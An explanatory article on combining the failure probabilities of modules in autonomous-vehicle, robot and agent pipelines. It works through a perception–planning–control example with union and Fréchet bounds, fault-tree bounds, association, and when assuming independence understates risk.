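# Combining module failure probabilities: union bounds, Fréchet bounds, copulas and other ways to handle dependence

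## Pipelines, module failures and dependence

Combining module failure probabilities means working out how often a system fails from how often each of its parts fails. Reliability engineers have long done this for fuel pumps and microprocessors. The same problem now arises for autonomous vehicles and robots, whose parts are software modules, many of them neural networks. Their makers often have a failure probability for each module but none for the whole system. The module probabilities alone do not determine the system's failure probability, because it also depends on how often the modules fail together.

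### The pipeline and its contracts

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving stack as a sequence. Cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and other sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer places the vehicle on a map. Perception detects and classifies the objects around it. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning generates a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands. Three stages are enough for combining failures: perception, planning (including prediction) and control.

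Some newer systems have no such stages. In 2024 Tesla replaced its whole stack, from camera input to actuation, with a single neural network, and Nebot and Berrio Perez think this end-to-end approach is becoming a dominant commercial strategy. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) still describes the state of the art as predominantly modular. An end-to-end network has a single failure probability and nothing to combine, so everything below concerns modular systems.

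Dividing a system into modules makes safety work easier. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each module separately and update one without assuring the whole system again, provided every module performs to its specification. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), who present *ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying such systems piece by piece, similarly note that any change to the system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but if components are tested separately, only the changed ones need new tests.

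A module's specification is a contract. Vin and colleagues give the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The perception system must output the distance to the car in front within a given error. The control system must brake fully if that distance falls below a danger threshold, which depends on the current speed. The actuator must reduce the speed by a given amount under full braking. If all three contracts hold, and someone has proved that together they imply the safety goal, the car does not hit the one in front.

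Usually nobody can show that a neural network always keeps its contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which limit what a perception module may output in a given situation. Because the real module depends on its environment in complicated ways, the paper checks conformance on input-output data. This check gives the frequency with which the module conforms, so the contract comes with a probability. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, gave an early formal version, in which a component satisfies a contract "with level α" if the probability of a run that breaks it is at most 1 − α. A manufacturer could then ask a supplier for a component that keeps its contract on at least 90% of runs.

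*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same idea for agents that run on large language models, such as a service robot in a care home. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks that the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and a third monitors the physical execution. Each layer has its own probabilistic contract.

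A module fails on a given mission or input when it violates its contract, meaning its stated guarantee. Assume-guarantee contracts also state an assumption about the inputs, and Vin and colleagues count a run as satisfying the contract whenever that assumption is false. If planning's contract assumes a correct picture of the road, planning cannot break it on a mission where perception got the road wrong, however bad the resulting path. If every bad path counts as a planning failure instead, planning failures cluster on those missions. In the example that follows, a broken guarantee counts as a failure whatever inputs the module received.

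### A running example

If a vehicle's perception, planning and control modules fail with probability 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 per mission, then 10,000 missions will include about 200 perception failures, 100 planning failures and 50 control failures. A mission here is one drive. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a journey that ends after a pre-set duration or when an accident happens.

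The figures are invented, and they are large to keep the arithmetic readable. They are not accident rates. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate that would match an average German driver at below 10⁻⁵ per hour. In their model, some hazards that perception misses resolve themselves, and some that it detects still end in a crash. The figures are also treated as exact, whereas real ones come from tests and are uncertain.

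Some vocabulary. An event is anything that either happens or does not happen on a given mission. Write $F_1$ for the event that perception fails, $F_2$ for planning and $F_3$ for control. A module's marginal failure probability is the probability that it fails, whatever the others do, so $P(F_1) = 0.02$. The intersection $F_1 \cap F_2$ is the event that both modules fail on the same mission, and its probability is their overlap. The union $F_1 \cup F_2$ is the event that at least one of them fails. The conditional probability

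$$P(F_2 \mid F_1) = \frac{P(F_1 \cap F_2)}{P(F_1)}$$

is the share of perception's failures on which planning fails too.

Two failures are independent if $P(F_1 \cap F_2) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2)$. Equivalently, $P(F_2 \mid F_1) = P(F_2)$, so learning that perception has failed does not change the probability that planning has failed. With three or more modules, the product rule has to hold for every group, not only for pairs. Car-safety engineers use the same test, and exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* defines a dependent failure as one whose joint probability is not the simple product of the separate probabilities. The joint distribution gives the probability of every pattern of successes and failures. Three modules have eight patterns, from "all work" to "all fail".

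A series system fails if any module fails, so its failure is the union of the module failures, which is $F_1 \cup F_2 \cup F_3$ for the three-module vehicle. A redundant system fails only if all its parallel modules fail, so its failure is the intersection. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, includes independence among the assumptions of both the series and the parallel model. It is better to treat independence separately from the system's structure. An engineer can read off a diagram which combinations of failures bring the system down, but someone has to check whether the failures are independent, because that depends on how the modules behave in the world.

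A variant of the example adds a second perception channel, which also fails with probability 0.02. Perception then fails only if both channels fail. If $F_1'$ is the event that the second channel fails, the vehicle fails when $(F_1 \cap F_1') \cup F_2 \cup F_3$ occurs. This is a series system in which one component is a redundant pair.

Real vehicles have this structure. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, splits its perception into a camera-only subsystem and a lidar and radar subsystem. It states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which is the formula for independent failures. This example leaves out false alarms, which become more frequent if the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025)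 describes the safety case behind BMW's first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. To limit false alarms, its examples use three sensors, and the car brakes when two of them agree.

### Same module figures, different systems

Consider perception and planning alone. Every mission falls into one of four cells, according to which of the two modules failed. If the failures are independent, 10,000 missions divide on average like this:

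| | Planning fails | Planning works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Perception works | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Now suppose that planning tends to fail when perception does:

| | Planning fails | Planning works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Perception works | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

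In both tables, testing perception alone would reveal 200 failures, and testing planning alone would reveal 100. But in one table, the conditional probability that planning fails given that perception has failed is 1%, and a series system of the two modules fails on 298 missions. In the other, the conditional probability is 30%, and the system fails on 240 missions.

With the totals fixed, any one cell determines the other three, so for two modules the only missing number is the overlap, the probability that both fail. Three modules have eight patterns of failure and success, whose probabilities sum to 1, which leaves seven free numbers. The marginals supply three, and the other four are the three pairwise overlaps and the probability that all three modules fail together. Adding the second perception channel as a fourth module raises the number missing to eleven.

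The joint failure probability can matter far more for a redundant pair, which fails only when both channels fail. If two perception channels each fail on 200 of 10,000 missions and their failures are independent, they fail together on about 4 missions. If they instead fail together on 60, the pair fails fifteen times as often, and testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference.

*Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) proves that a rule that uses only the marginals can't be right for two systems that have the same marginals but different correct answers, because it returns the same answer for both. Baral then simulated a pipeline in which one module estimated an obstacle's position and another estimated its velocity. The pipeline combined the two estimates to predict where the obstacle would be three seconds later. Each module's description of its own errors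 was correct throughout, and only the correlation between the errors changed.

Baral computed prediction intervals that would contain the true position 95% of the time if the errors were independent. The intervals contained it 86.46% of the time when the correlation was +0.9, and 99.98% of the time when it was −0.9. In a related crossing task at +0.9, a simulated robot that assumed independence had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, against 8.7 for one that used the true correlation. At −0.9, assuming independence made the robot stop more than it needed to. The set-up was deliberately simple, with two modules, Gaussian errors and correlations that Baral chose. It shows how correlation can affect the results, but the strength of the correlation between real modules' failures would have to be measured.

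Working from module figures still has the advantage of needing less test data. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. After allowing for the small sample and assuming independence, they calculate a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that at least two of the three miss the pedestrian. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data. The saving depends on the independence assumption, which they make only for a first analysis and drop later in the same document.

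### Where dependence comes from

Dependence between module failures has ordinary causes:

- Shared hard inputs: some situations are difficult for several modules at once, as when radar and lidar both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, or a slippery road impairs steering and braking together (both are examples from Werling and colleagues).
- Shared training data or a shared model: two networks that learned from the same examples are likely to have the same blind spots, which is why Werling and colleagues call for separate datasets for the radar, lidar and camera channels.
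- Errors passed downstream: perception misclassifies a traffic light and planning then chooses a dangerous path, to take the case in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).
- Shared hardware: when one power supply feeds two redundant units, its failure stops both, an example from course notes at UHCL, the University of Houston–Clear Lake.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes cascading failures, in which errors pass downstream, from common cause failures, in which a single event or root cause directly makes several elements fail. Werling and colleagues think technical measures are often enough to deal with common causes that are hardware or software faults. When nothing is broken but the sensors are not good enough for the scene, using different sensor types reduces the influence of common factors but does not remove it, so they think a risk assessment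 has to model the dependence.

An analyst who has failure probabilities for three modules but no joint data can either assume nothing about how the failures depend on each other, or model that dependence in the hope of a tighter estimate of the system's failure probability. Whether the model is worth using depends on how much it tightens the estimate and how serious the consequences are if the model is wrong.

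## Bounds from module failure rates alone: Boole and Fréchet

However its modules' failures depend on each other, the three-module vehicle fails on at least 2% and at most 3.5% of its missions. A range like that is often good enough for a series system of reliable modules. Such bounds are much less useful for two redundant channels, because the upper bound on the probability that both fail is the failure probability of the more reliable channel alone.

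### Adding up the failures

The vehicle averages 350 module failures per 10,000 missions (200 + 100 + 50). Every failed mission has at least one module failure, so on average at most 350 missions fail, however the module failures are distributed across missions.

The general proof is the same count. Write $p_i = P(F_i)$ for the marginal failure probabilities of $m$ modules in series, and let $N$ be the number of modules that fail on a given mission. Score the mission 1 if the system fails and 0 if it works. The score is never larger than $N$, because a failed mission has $N \ge 1$. So the average score, which is the system's failure probability, is at most the average of $N$. That average is the sum of the marginals, whatever the dependence:

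$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\le\; E[N] \;=\; p_1 + \dots + p_m.$$

This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. A mission with three module failures adds three to the sum but is only one failed mission, so the bound is too high by the number of failures after the first in each mission. In the earlier table where perception and planning failed together on 60 missions, the bound for those two modules is 300 failed missions and the true number is 240. A figure is conservative if it overstates the true failure probability and anti-conservative if it understates it. If the marginals are correct, the union bound is never anti-conservative.

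Engineers also use the inequality in reverse, to divide up a risk budget. If the vehicle may fail on at most 1% of missions, its makers can allot 0.6% to perception, 0.3% to planning and 0.1% to control, and each team can work to its own figure without studying the other two modules. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does this inside a single controller that re-optimises its next moves as it runs. A limit on the probability of breaking at least one constraint is awkward to compute with, so the paper replaces it with a separate limit for each constraint. The separate limits add up to no more than the original one.

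CORE, a robot safety framework described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), uses the union bound to combine two different risks. A vision-language model turns camera images into safety rules, such as keeping clear of the area around a wet-floor sign. A mapping stage marks those areas on the robot's map, and a controller keeps the robot out of them. This fails if perception misses a hazard. More images help less than one might hope, because a hazard that is hard to detect in one is usually hard to detect in the next.

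Ravichandran and colleagues therefore split the total risk δ, setting aside γ for the worst environments, where their model of detection may be wrong. For the remaining environments, they bound the probability of entering an undetected unsafe region by δ − γ. By the union bound, the two risks add up to at most δ. With δ = 0.1 and a third of it set aside, they guarantee that 90% of trajectories are safe.

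The third is chosen rather than measured, so the guarantee depends on whether such environments really are that rare and whether the detection model is right everywhere else. In simulation, CORE succeeded on 28 of 30 tasks designed to lead the robot into danger, which is consistent with the guarantee but too few runs to confirm it.

### The Fréchet bounds

The union bound is the upper end of a range. The lower end is simpler still: the system fails whenever perception fails, so it can't fail less often than perception does. Together with the matching limits for an intersection, this gives the Fréchet bounds:

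$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_m) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The upper limit on the intersection holds because the modules can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. The lower limit is the union bound applied to successes. The probability that at least one module works is at most $\sum_i (1-p_i)$, so the probability that all of them fail is at least $1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)$, which equals $\sum_i p_i - (m-1)$.

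George Boole gave the limits for the probability of an intersection in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these limits are the best possible when nothing is known about dependence. Ferson and Sentz (2017) write in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees* that critics often call Boole's treatment cavalier or even wrong, but that he understood what follows from assuming nothing about dependence.

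"Best possible" means that for each end of each range, some joint distribution with the given marginals lands exactly on it. For the three-module vehicle, number the missions from 1 to 10,000 and choose which ones each module fails on:

| | Perception fails on | Planning fails on | Control fails on | Failed missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint failures | 1–200 | 201–300 | 301–350 | 350 |
| Nested failures | 1–200 | 1–100 | 1–50 | 200 |

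Separate tests of the three modules would give the same results in both rows and could not rule out any system failure probability in between. If half the missions follow the disjoint pattern and half the nested one, the marginals stay the same and the system fails on 2.75% of missions. Other mixtures give the remaining values from 2% to 3.5%. This range is the identified interval, the set of system failure probabilities consistent with the information supplied. More testing of the modules one at a time would not shrink it, because the example already treats the marginals as exact.

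The construction works for any number of modules and any individual failure probabilities. On each mission, a pointer stops at a uniformly random point on a circle of circumference 1. Each module has an arc as long as its failure probability, and it fails when the pointer stops inside that arc.

- If all the arcs start at the same point, the failures are nested. The union is then the longest arc and the intersection is the shortest. Failures like these are called comonotone: they are as positively dependent as the marginals allow.
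- If the arcs follow one another end to end, the failures are disjoint and the union is the sum. When the sum exceeds 1, the arcs cover the whole circle and the system always fails.
- For the smallest possible intersection, lay the arcs for success end to end instead. All modules fail only where the circle is left uncovered, which has length $\sum_i p_i - (m-1)$, or zero if the success arcs cover everything.

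For the vehicle, the union bound of 0.035 is at most 1.75 times the true failure probability, which can't be below 0.02. With $m$ modules the factor is at most $m$, because the sum of $m$ numbers is at most $m$ times the largest. It reaches $m$ only if all the modules fail equally often and on the same missions. So the bound is tightest, relative to the true probability, when one module fails far more often than the rest. An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable in much safety work, where the question is often whether a failure rate is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a million.

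The bounds are less useful for redundant modules. If two perception channels each fail on 2% of missions, the probability that both fail on the same mission is between 0 and 0.02. At the upper end, the channels always fail on the same missions, so the second channel adds no protection. The full vehicle with duplicated perception fails with probability between 0.01 and 0.035. The upper limit is the same as with a single channel, so a safety case that relies on it can't claim any benefit from the extra hardware.

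Two real channels are unlikely to fail on exactly the same missions, but they could plausibly come close. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) suggest that nested failures may be a better description than independent ones when components come from one vendor, share a repair history or sit in the same fire. They can also imagine the opposite extreme. If one of two redundant safety systems always responds first to a certain kind of event, only that system wears from those events, and the two may tend to fail at different times.

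### When the bounds are uninformative

A union bound of 1 or more is no information, since every probability is at most 1. In terms of success, with $r_i = 1 - p_i$ for the reliability of module $i$, the lower limit on the probability that everything works is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i r_i - (m-1)\Big),$$

and it is zero once the average reliability is $1 - 1/m$ or less. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), whose *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* is about chains of AI agents, give the example of four components that each succeed 75% of the time. Their certified success probability is exactly zero. Better modules only postpone the problem: at 99% reliability the limit reaches zero with 100 modules, and at 99.9% with 1,000.

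The zero is attainable in principle. If four modules each fail on a quarter of missions and no two fail on the same mission, one of them is always broken and the system never works. But it is hard to think of a real pipeline that behaves this way, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call the bound "right and useless" in this regime.

Whether a system is in that regime depends mostly on how many modules it has and how often they fail. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative numbers for their care-home robot, whose three layers keep their contracts with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. These are poor figures for a safety-critical system, but the lower bound on overall success is still 0.77, not far below the 0.787 that independence would give. If the middle layer drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

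Their conclusion that no strengthening elsewhere makes up for one weak layer is too strong for this bound. The bound is a sum, so a gain in one layer offsets an equal loss in another. The drop from 0.90 to 0.75 lowers the bound by 0.15, and making the other two layers perfect would add back only 0.13. Had the middle layer dropped to 0.80 instead, raising the others to 0.99 and 0.98 would have restored the original bound of 0.77.

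The union bound weakens when a module runs repeatedly, just as it does when modules are added. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated robot arm slides a box into a narrow bookcase slot. Its controller repeatedly solves for a new motion, and each solution is safe over its own planning horizon with probability at least 0.90. Adding up the risks guarantees at least a 10% chance that nine solutions in a row are all safe, but gives no guarantee for ten or more. The paper points out that successive horizons overlap, so the safety events are related in ways that the union bound does not use. The real risk may be far lower, but a guarantee for a longer task would need either safer individual solutions or some information about the dependence.

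### Passing the bounds through a fault tree

Most systems are neither purely series nor purely redundant. A fault tree describes such a system as a hierarchy of gates that leads from basic failures up to the failure of the whole. An OR gate stands for a union and an AND gate for an intersection, so the Fréchet bounds apply at each one. What comes out of a gate is a range, and the next gate has to accept ranges as inputs. If one input has a probability between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the other between $b_1$ and $b_2$, the rules for two inputs are:

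| Gate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0,\ a_1 + b_1 - 1)$ | $\min(a_2,\ b_2)$ |
| OR | $\max(a_1,\ b_1)$ | $\min(1,\ a_2 + b_2)$ |

For the vehicle with duplicated perception, the AND gate over the two channels gives [0, 0.02]. Combining this with planning through an OR gate gives [0.01, 0.03], and adding control through another gives [0.01, 0.035]. Such calculations belong to probability bounds analysis, a set of methods for propagating bounds on probabilities through a model. The same rules work when the marginals are themselves uncertain. If we know only that perception fails on between 1.5% and 2.5% of missions, the original three-module vehicle fails on between 1.5% and 4%.

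Ferson and colleagues apply the rules to a textbook example, a pump that fills a pressure tank. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the relay that runs the pump motor fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any one of three parts of the emergency shut-off. The six components fail with probabilities between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per demand. If all six failures are independent, as is traditionally assumed, the rupture probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Without any assumption about dependence, it lies between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the true risk could be about four times the estimate that assumes independence.

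Nearly all of that increase comes from the tree's only AND gate, which joins the pressure switch to the shut-off. Under independence its output is around 10⁻⁸, which is negligible, but if the failures are nested it is 10⁻⁴, more than everything else in the tree combined. Assuming independence at this gate but not at any OR gate keeps the upper end at about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer with limited time should therefore study dependence at the AND gates first. Ferson and colleagues think analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default and justify any narrower assumption with evidence. That seems right for AND gates, but at OR gates with small probabilities the choice hardly changes the upper end.

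Gate-by-gate calculation has a weakness when the same event appears in more than one branch. For example, suppose a car brakes when two of its three sensors agree, as in the BMW examples, and each sensor misses an obstacle on 2% of missions. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss. The fault tree has an AND gate for each pair of sensors and an OR gate on top, so each sensor appears twice. Each AND gate gives bounds of [0, 0.02], and the OR gate gives [0, 0.06].

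The true upper limit is half that. The sensors produce 600 misses in 10,000 missions, and every failure to brake involves at least two, so there can be at most 300 such failures. Three hundred is possible: each of the three pairs misses together on a different set of 100 missions. (This is worse than a single sensor, which fails on 200. With nothing known about dependence, even majority voting could do harm.)

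The gate-by-gate figure is too high because it combines worst cases that can't happen together. Each AND gate reaches 0.02 only if its two sensors fail on exactly the same missions, and the OR gate reaches 0.06 only if no two pairs fail on the same mission. But if sensor 1 always fails with sensor 2 and with sensor 3, all three pairs fail on the same 200 missions.

Rewriting a fault tree algebraically can sometimes remove repeated events. Suppose a shared power supply fails with probability 0.005, two sensors each fail with probability 0.015, and each of two perception channels fails if either the supply or its own sensor fails. Calculating gate by gate puts the probability of losing both channels in [0, 0.02]. But that probability must be at least 0.005, because a supply failure alone disables both channels. Rewriting the tree as "the supply fails, or both sensors fail" includes each event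 only once and gives the correct range, [0.005, 0.02]. If no event repeats and the dependence is unknown at every gate, the gate-by-gate range is the tightest possible.

Majority voting can't be rewritten this way. Ferson and Sentz note, in discussing later work by Theodore Hailperin, that finding the tightest bounds generally takes linear programming, in effect a search over all joint distributions that fit the marginals. Ferson and colleagues warn that the general problem is NP-hard, so large trees with many repeated events may be impractical to solve. The gate-by-gate calculation takes only about four operations per input. Its range may be wider than necessary, but it contains the true value if the marginals and the tree are correct.

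## When assuming independence is safe and when it is not

The usual way to combine module failure probabilities into one system figure is to assume that the failures are independent and multiply. The three-module vehicle then works with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, so it fails on 3.465% of missions. Two perception channels that each fail on 2% of missions both fail on 0.04%. If the failures are dependent, the vehicle's figure can be only slightly too low, because the union bound is 3.5%. The figure for the two channels could be fifty times too low, since they might always fail together.

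### Two modules

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if module $i$ fails on a mission and 0 if it works. The average of $Z_i$ is $p_i$. The product $Z_1Z_2$ is 1 only when both modules fail, so its average is their overlap. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

$$c = \mathrm{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2) = P(F_1 \cap F_2) - p_1p_2.$$

The probability of the union is $p_1 + p_2$ minus the overlap, so

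$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = p_1p_2 + c, \qquad P(F_1 \cup F_2) = p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2 - c.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the independence figures, so both are off by exactly $|c|$, in opposite directions. If two modules tend to fail together, assuming independence overstates the failure probability of a series system and understates that of a redundant one. The reverse is true if they tend to fail on different missions.

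The error has the same absolute size in both systems but matters far more in the redundant one. In the earlier table where perception and planning failed together on 60 missions in 10,000, the covariance is 0.0058, or 58 missions. Assuming independence gives 298 series failures instead of the true 240, and 2 joint failures instead of the true 60.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) works through a similar case, a pipeline with one step that classifies network traffic and another that identifies the type of attack. Suppose each step fails 5% of the time and the correlation between the failures is 0.298, the average that Li measured. The covariance is the correlation times the product of the standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ for each step, which gives 0.298 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.0142. The probability that at least one step fails is then 8.3%,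 about 15% lower than the 9.75% that independence gives. The probability that both fail is 1.67%, which is 6.7 times the 0.25% that independence gives. Li's pipeline is a series system, so the 6.7 would apply to system failure only if the same two steps were used redundantly.

For a given positive correlation, assuming independence underestimates a redundant system's failure probability by a larger factor when module failures are rarer. For two modules with equal failure probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the probability that both fail is $1 + \rho(1-p)/p$ times what it would be under independence. If the correlation stayed at 0.298 and each module failed once in a thousand missions, both would fail about 300 times as often as they would if they were independent. A series system, which fails if either module does, would still fail only about 15% less often than under independence.

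### Association

With three modules, pairwise covariances are no longer enough. Write $h_i = 1 - Z_i$ for success and $r_i = 1 - p_i$ for its probability. A formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues prove for any number of modules becomes, for three in series,

$$P(\text{all work}) - r_1r_2r_3 = \mathrm{Cov}(h_1,\, h_2h_3) + r_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_2, h_3).$$

The term $\mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_2h_3)$ compares module 1 with the event that the other two both work, and pairwise data do not determine it.

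Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a Boeing research report, gave a condition that covers all such terms at once. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) set out the general theory. Module failures are associated if

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(Z_1,\dots,Z_m),\; g(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\big) \ge 0$$

for every pair of increasing functions $f$ and $g$. "Increasing" here means that one more module failure never lowers the function's value.

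It is enough to check functions that only take the values 0 and 1. Apart from the constants, each one is the failure indicator of some system built from the modules, in which breaking another module never repairs the system. So module failures are associated if any two such systems fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. With two modules there are few systems to compare, and Esary and colleagues show that a non-negative covariance between the two failure indicators is sufficient.

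Association settles the direction of the error for any number of modules:

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \le 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P(F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_m) \ge \prod_i p_i.$$

For the intersection, we take $f = Z_1$ and $g = Z_2 \cdots Z_m$. Both are increasing, so the probability that all modules fail is at least $p_1$ times the probability that modules 2 to $m$ all fail. Repeating this for the remaining modules gives the lower bound $p_1 \cdots p_m$. The same argument applied to successes, which are associated whenever the failures are, gives the bound for the union.

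This can give a guarantee where the union bound gives none. In the earlier bookcase example, each of the robot arm controller's solutions was safe with probability at least 0.90, and the union bound guaranteed nothing for ten in a row. If the ten safety events are associated, all ten are safe with probability at least $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. That is still a poor guarantee, and someone would have to argue for the association, though overlapping planning horizons make it plausible.

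### Which failures are associated

Engineers usually have to argue for association from how the failures arise, because they can't check every pair of increasing functions against data. Esary and colleagues prove that independent variables are associated, and that increasing functions of associated variables are associated too. So an engineer can list independent root causes, such as the density of fog, a fault in the power supply and the noise in each sensor. If making any of these worse never prevents a module from failing, the module failures are associated.

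The same reasoning applies when scenes vary in a hidden difficulty. If harder scenes raise every module's failure probability, and the modules fail independently among scenes of equal difficulty, then their failures are associated overall. *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory* (Rosenbaum, 1984) uses a model of this kind for exam questions, with a hidden trait of the examinee in place of scene difficulty. The model implies non-negative covariances between increasing functions of the answers, so a clearly negative covariance is evidence against the model.

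The argument does not hold when a condition that hurts one module helps another. Suppose half of all missions take place at night. A camera channel fails on 3% of missions at night and 1% by day, a lidar channel fails on 1% at night and 3% by day, and within each half the two fail independently. Each channel fails on 2% of missions overall, but they fail together on only 0.03%, less than the 0.04% predicted by assuming independence overall. If the lidar had the same night and day failure rates as the camera, they would fail together on 0.05%.

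For more than two modules, reversing both inequalities takes a separate condition. *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) gives the condition that increasing functions of one group of modules never have positive covariance with increasing functions of a disjoint group. Failures that never coincide satisfy this condition, and the choice of contracts can produce them. If every contract assumes that everything upstream worked, and counts as kept when that assumption is false, at most one module can break its contract on any mission. The series failure probability is then exactly the sum of the marginals, and multiplying the modules' success probabilities gives a failure probability that is slightly too low.

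*Positively Correlated Normal Variables are Associated* (Pitt, 1982) shows that measurement errors with a normal distribution are associated if and only if none of their pairwise correlations is negative. Checking the correlation of each pair is therefore enough if a module fails when its error is too large in one particular direction, such as overestimating the distance to an obstacle.

If errors in either direction count as failures, raising an error can be an improvement, as when it goes from −3 to 0. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (2015) shows that, for jointly normal errors with mean zero and tolerance bands centred on zero, the probability that every error stays in its band is at least the product of the separate probabilities, whatever the signs of the correlations. Assuming independence is then conservative for a series system. It was unsafe in Baral's simulation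 at a correlation of +0.9, but the inequality doesn't apply there because the pipeline combined the two errors in a single prediction and the requirement applied to the combined error, not to each error separately.

### Positive correlation between pairs is not enough

Li constructs two joint distributions for three modules that agree on each module's failure probability and on the probability that any given pair fails together. In each distribution, all patterns with the same number of failures are equally likely.

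| | No failures | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 27% | 0% | 69% | 4% |
| Distribution B | 4% | 69% | 0% | 27% |

Under both distributions, each module fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. Independence would give 25%, so every pair is positively correlated. A series system fails with probability 0.73 under A and 0.96 under B, compared with 0.875 under independence. A redundant system of all three modules fails with probability 0.04 under A and 0.27 under B, compared with 0.125 under independence. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the failure probability of both systems under A and underestimates it for both under B. These results also show that neither distribution is associated.

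Under B, when module 1 works, at least one of the other two fails 92% of the time. When module 1 fails, that drops to 54%. Module 1's failure is positively correlated with each of the other modules' failures, but negatively correlated with the event that at least one of them fails. B is a three-module counterexample to the claim by Bhardwaj and colleagues that in a series system "dependence only helps". The claim is true for two positively correlated modules.

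Real modules rarely fail half the time, but the same problem occurs at lower failure rates. Suppose three redundant channels all fail on the same 4 missions in 10,000, and each also fails alone on 196 others. Each channel then fails on 200 missions and each pair fails together on 4, exactly as if they were independent. If all three were independent, they would fail together once in 125,000 missions. They actually fail together once in 2,500, fifty times as often, and no amount of pairwise testing would reveal this dependence.

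### How large the error can be

In a series system there is a ceiling on how far independence can understate the risk. Let $s$ be the sum of the marginals. The true failure probability is at most $\min(1, s)$. Because $1 - p \le e^{-p}$ for every $p$, the independence figure is at least $1 - e^{-s}$. So the true probability exceeds the independence figure by a factor of at most

$$\frac{\min(1, s)}{1 - e^{-s}} \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58.$$

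The ratio rises until $s = 1$, where it equals $e/(e-1)$, and then falls because the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator keeps growing. For small $s$, $1 - e^{-s}$ is close to $s - s^2/2$, so the ceiling is about $1 + s/2$. For the vehicle, with $s = 0.035$, the understatement is at most 1.8%. The actual gap, between 0.035 and 0.03465, is 1%, or 3.5 missions in 10,000.

There is therefore little reason to assume independence for reliable modules in series. The union bound is only slightly higher than the estimate that assumes independence, and it requires no evidence about how the failures are related. Assuming independence can still substantially overestimate the failure probability, since the vehicle fails on only 2% of missions if the failures are nested.

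Reaching the factor of 1.58 requires an unusual system. Suppose $n$ modules each fail on a fraction $1/n$ of missions, and each mission has exactly one module failure. The system always fails, but assuming independence gives a failure probability that approaches 63% as $n$ grows. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) use this example in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* to show that the limit is tight. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2022) find that the system's failure probability can still approach 1 even if every pair of these modules is independent. They also find that at other failure rates, pairwise independence lowers the union bound by up to a quarter.

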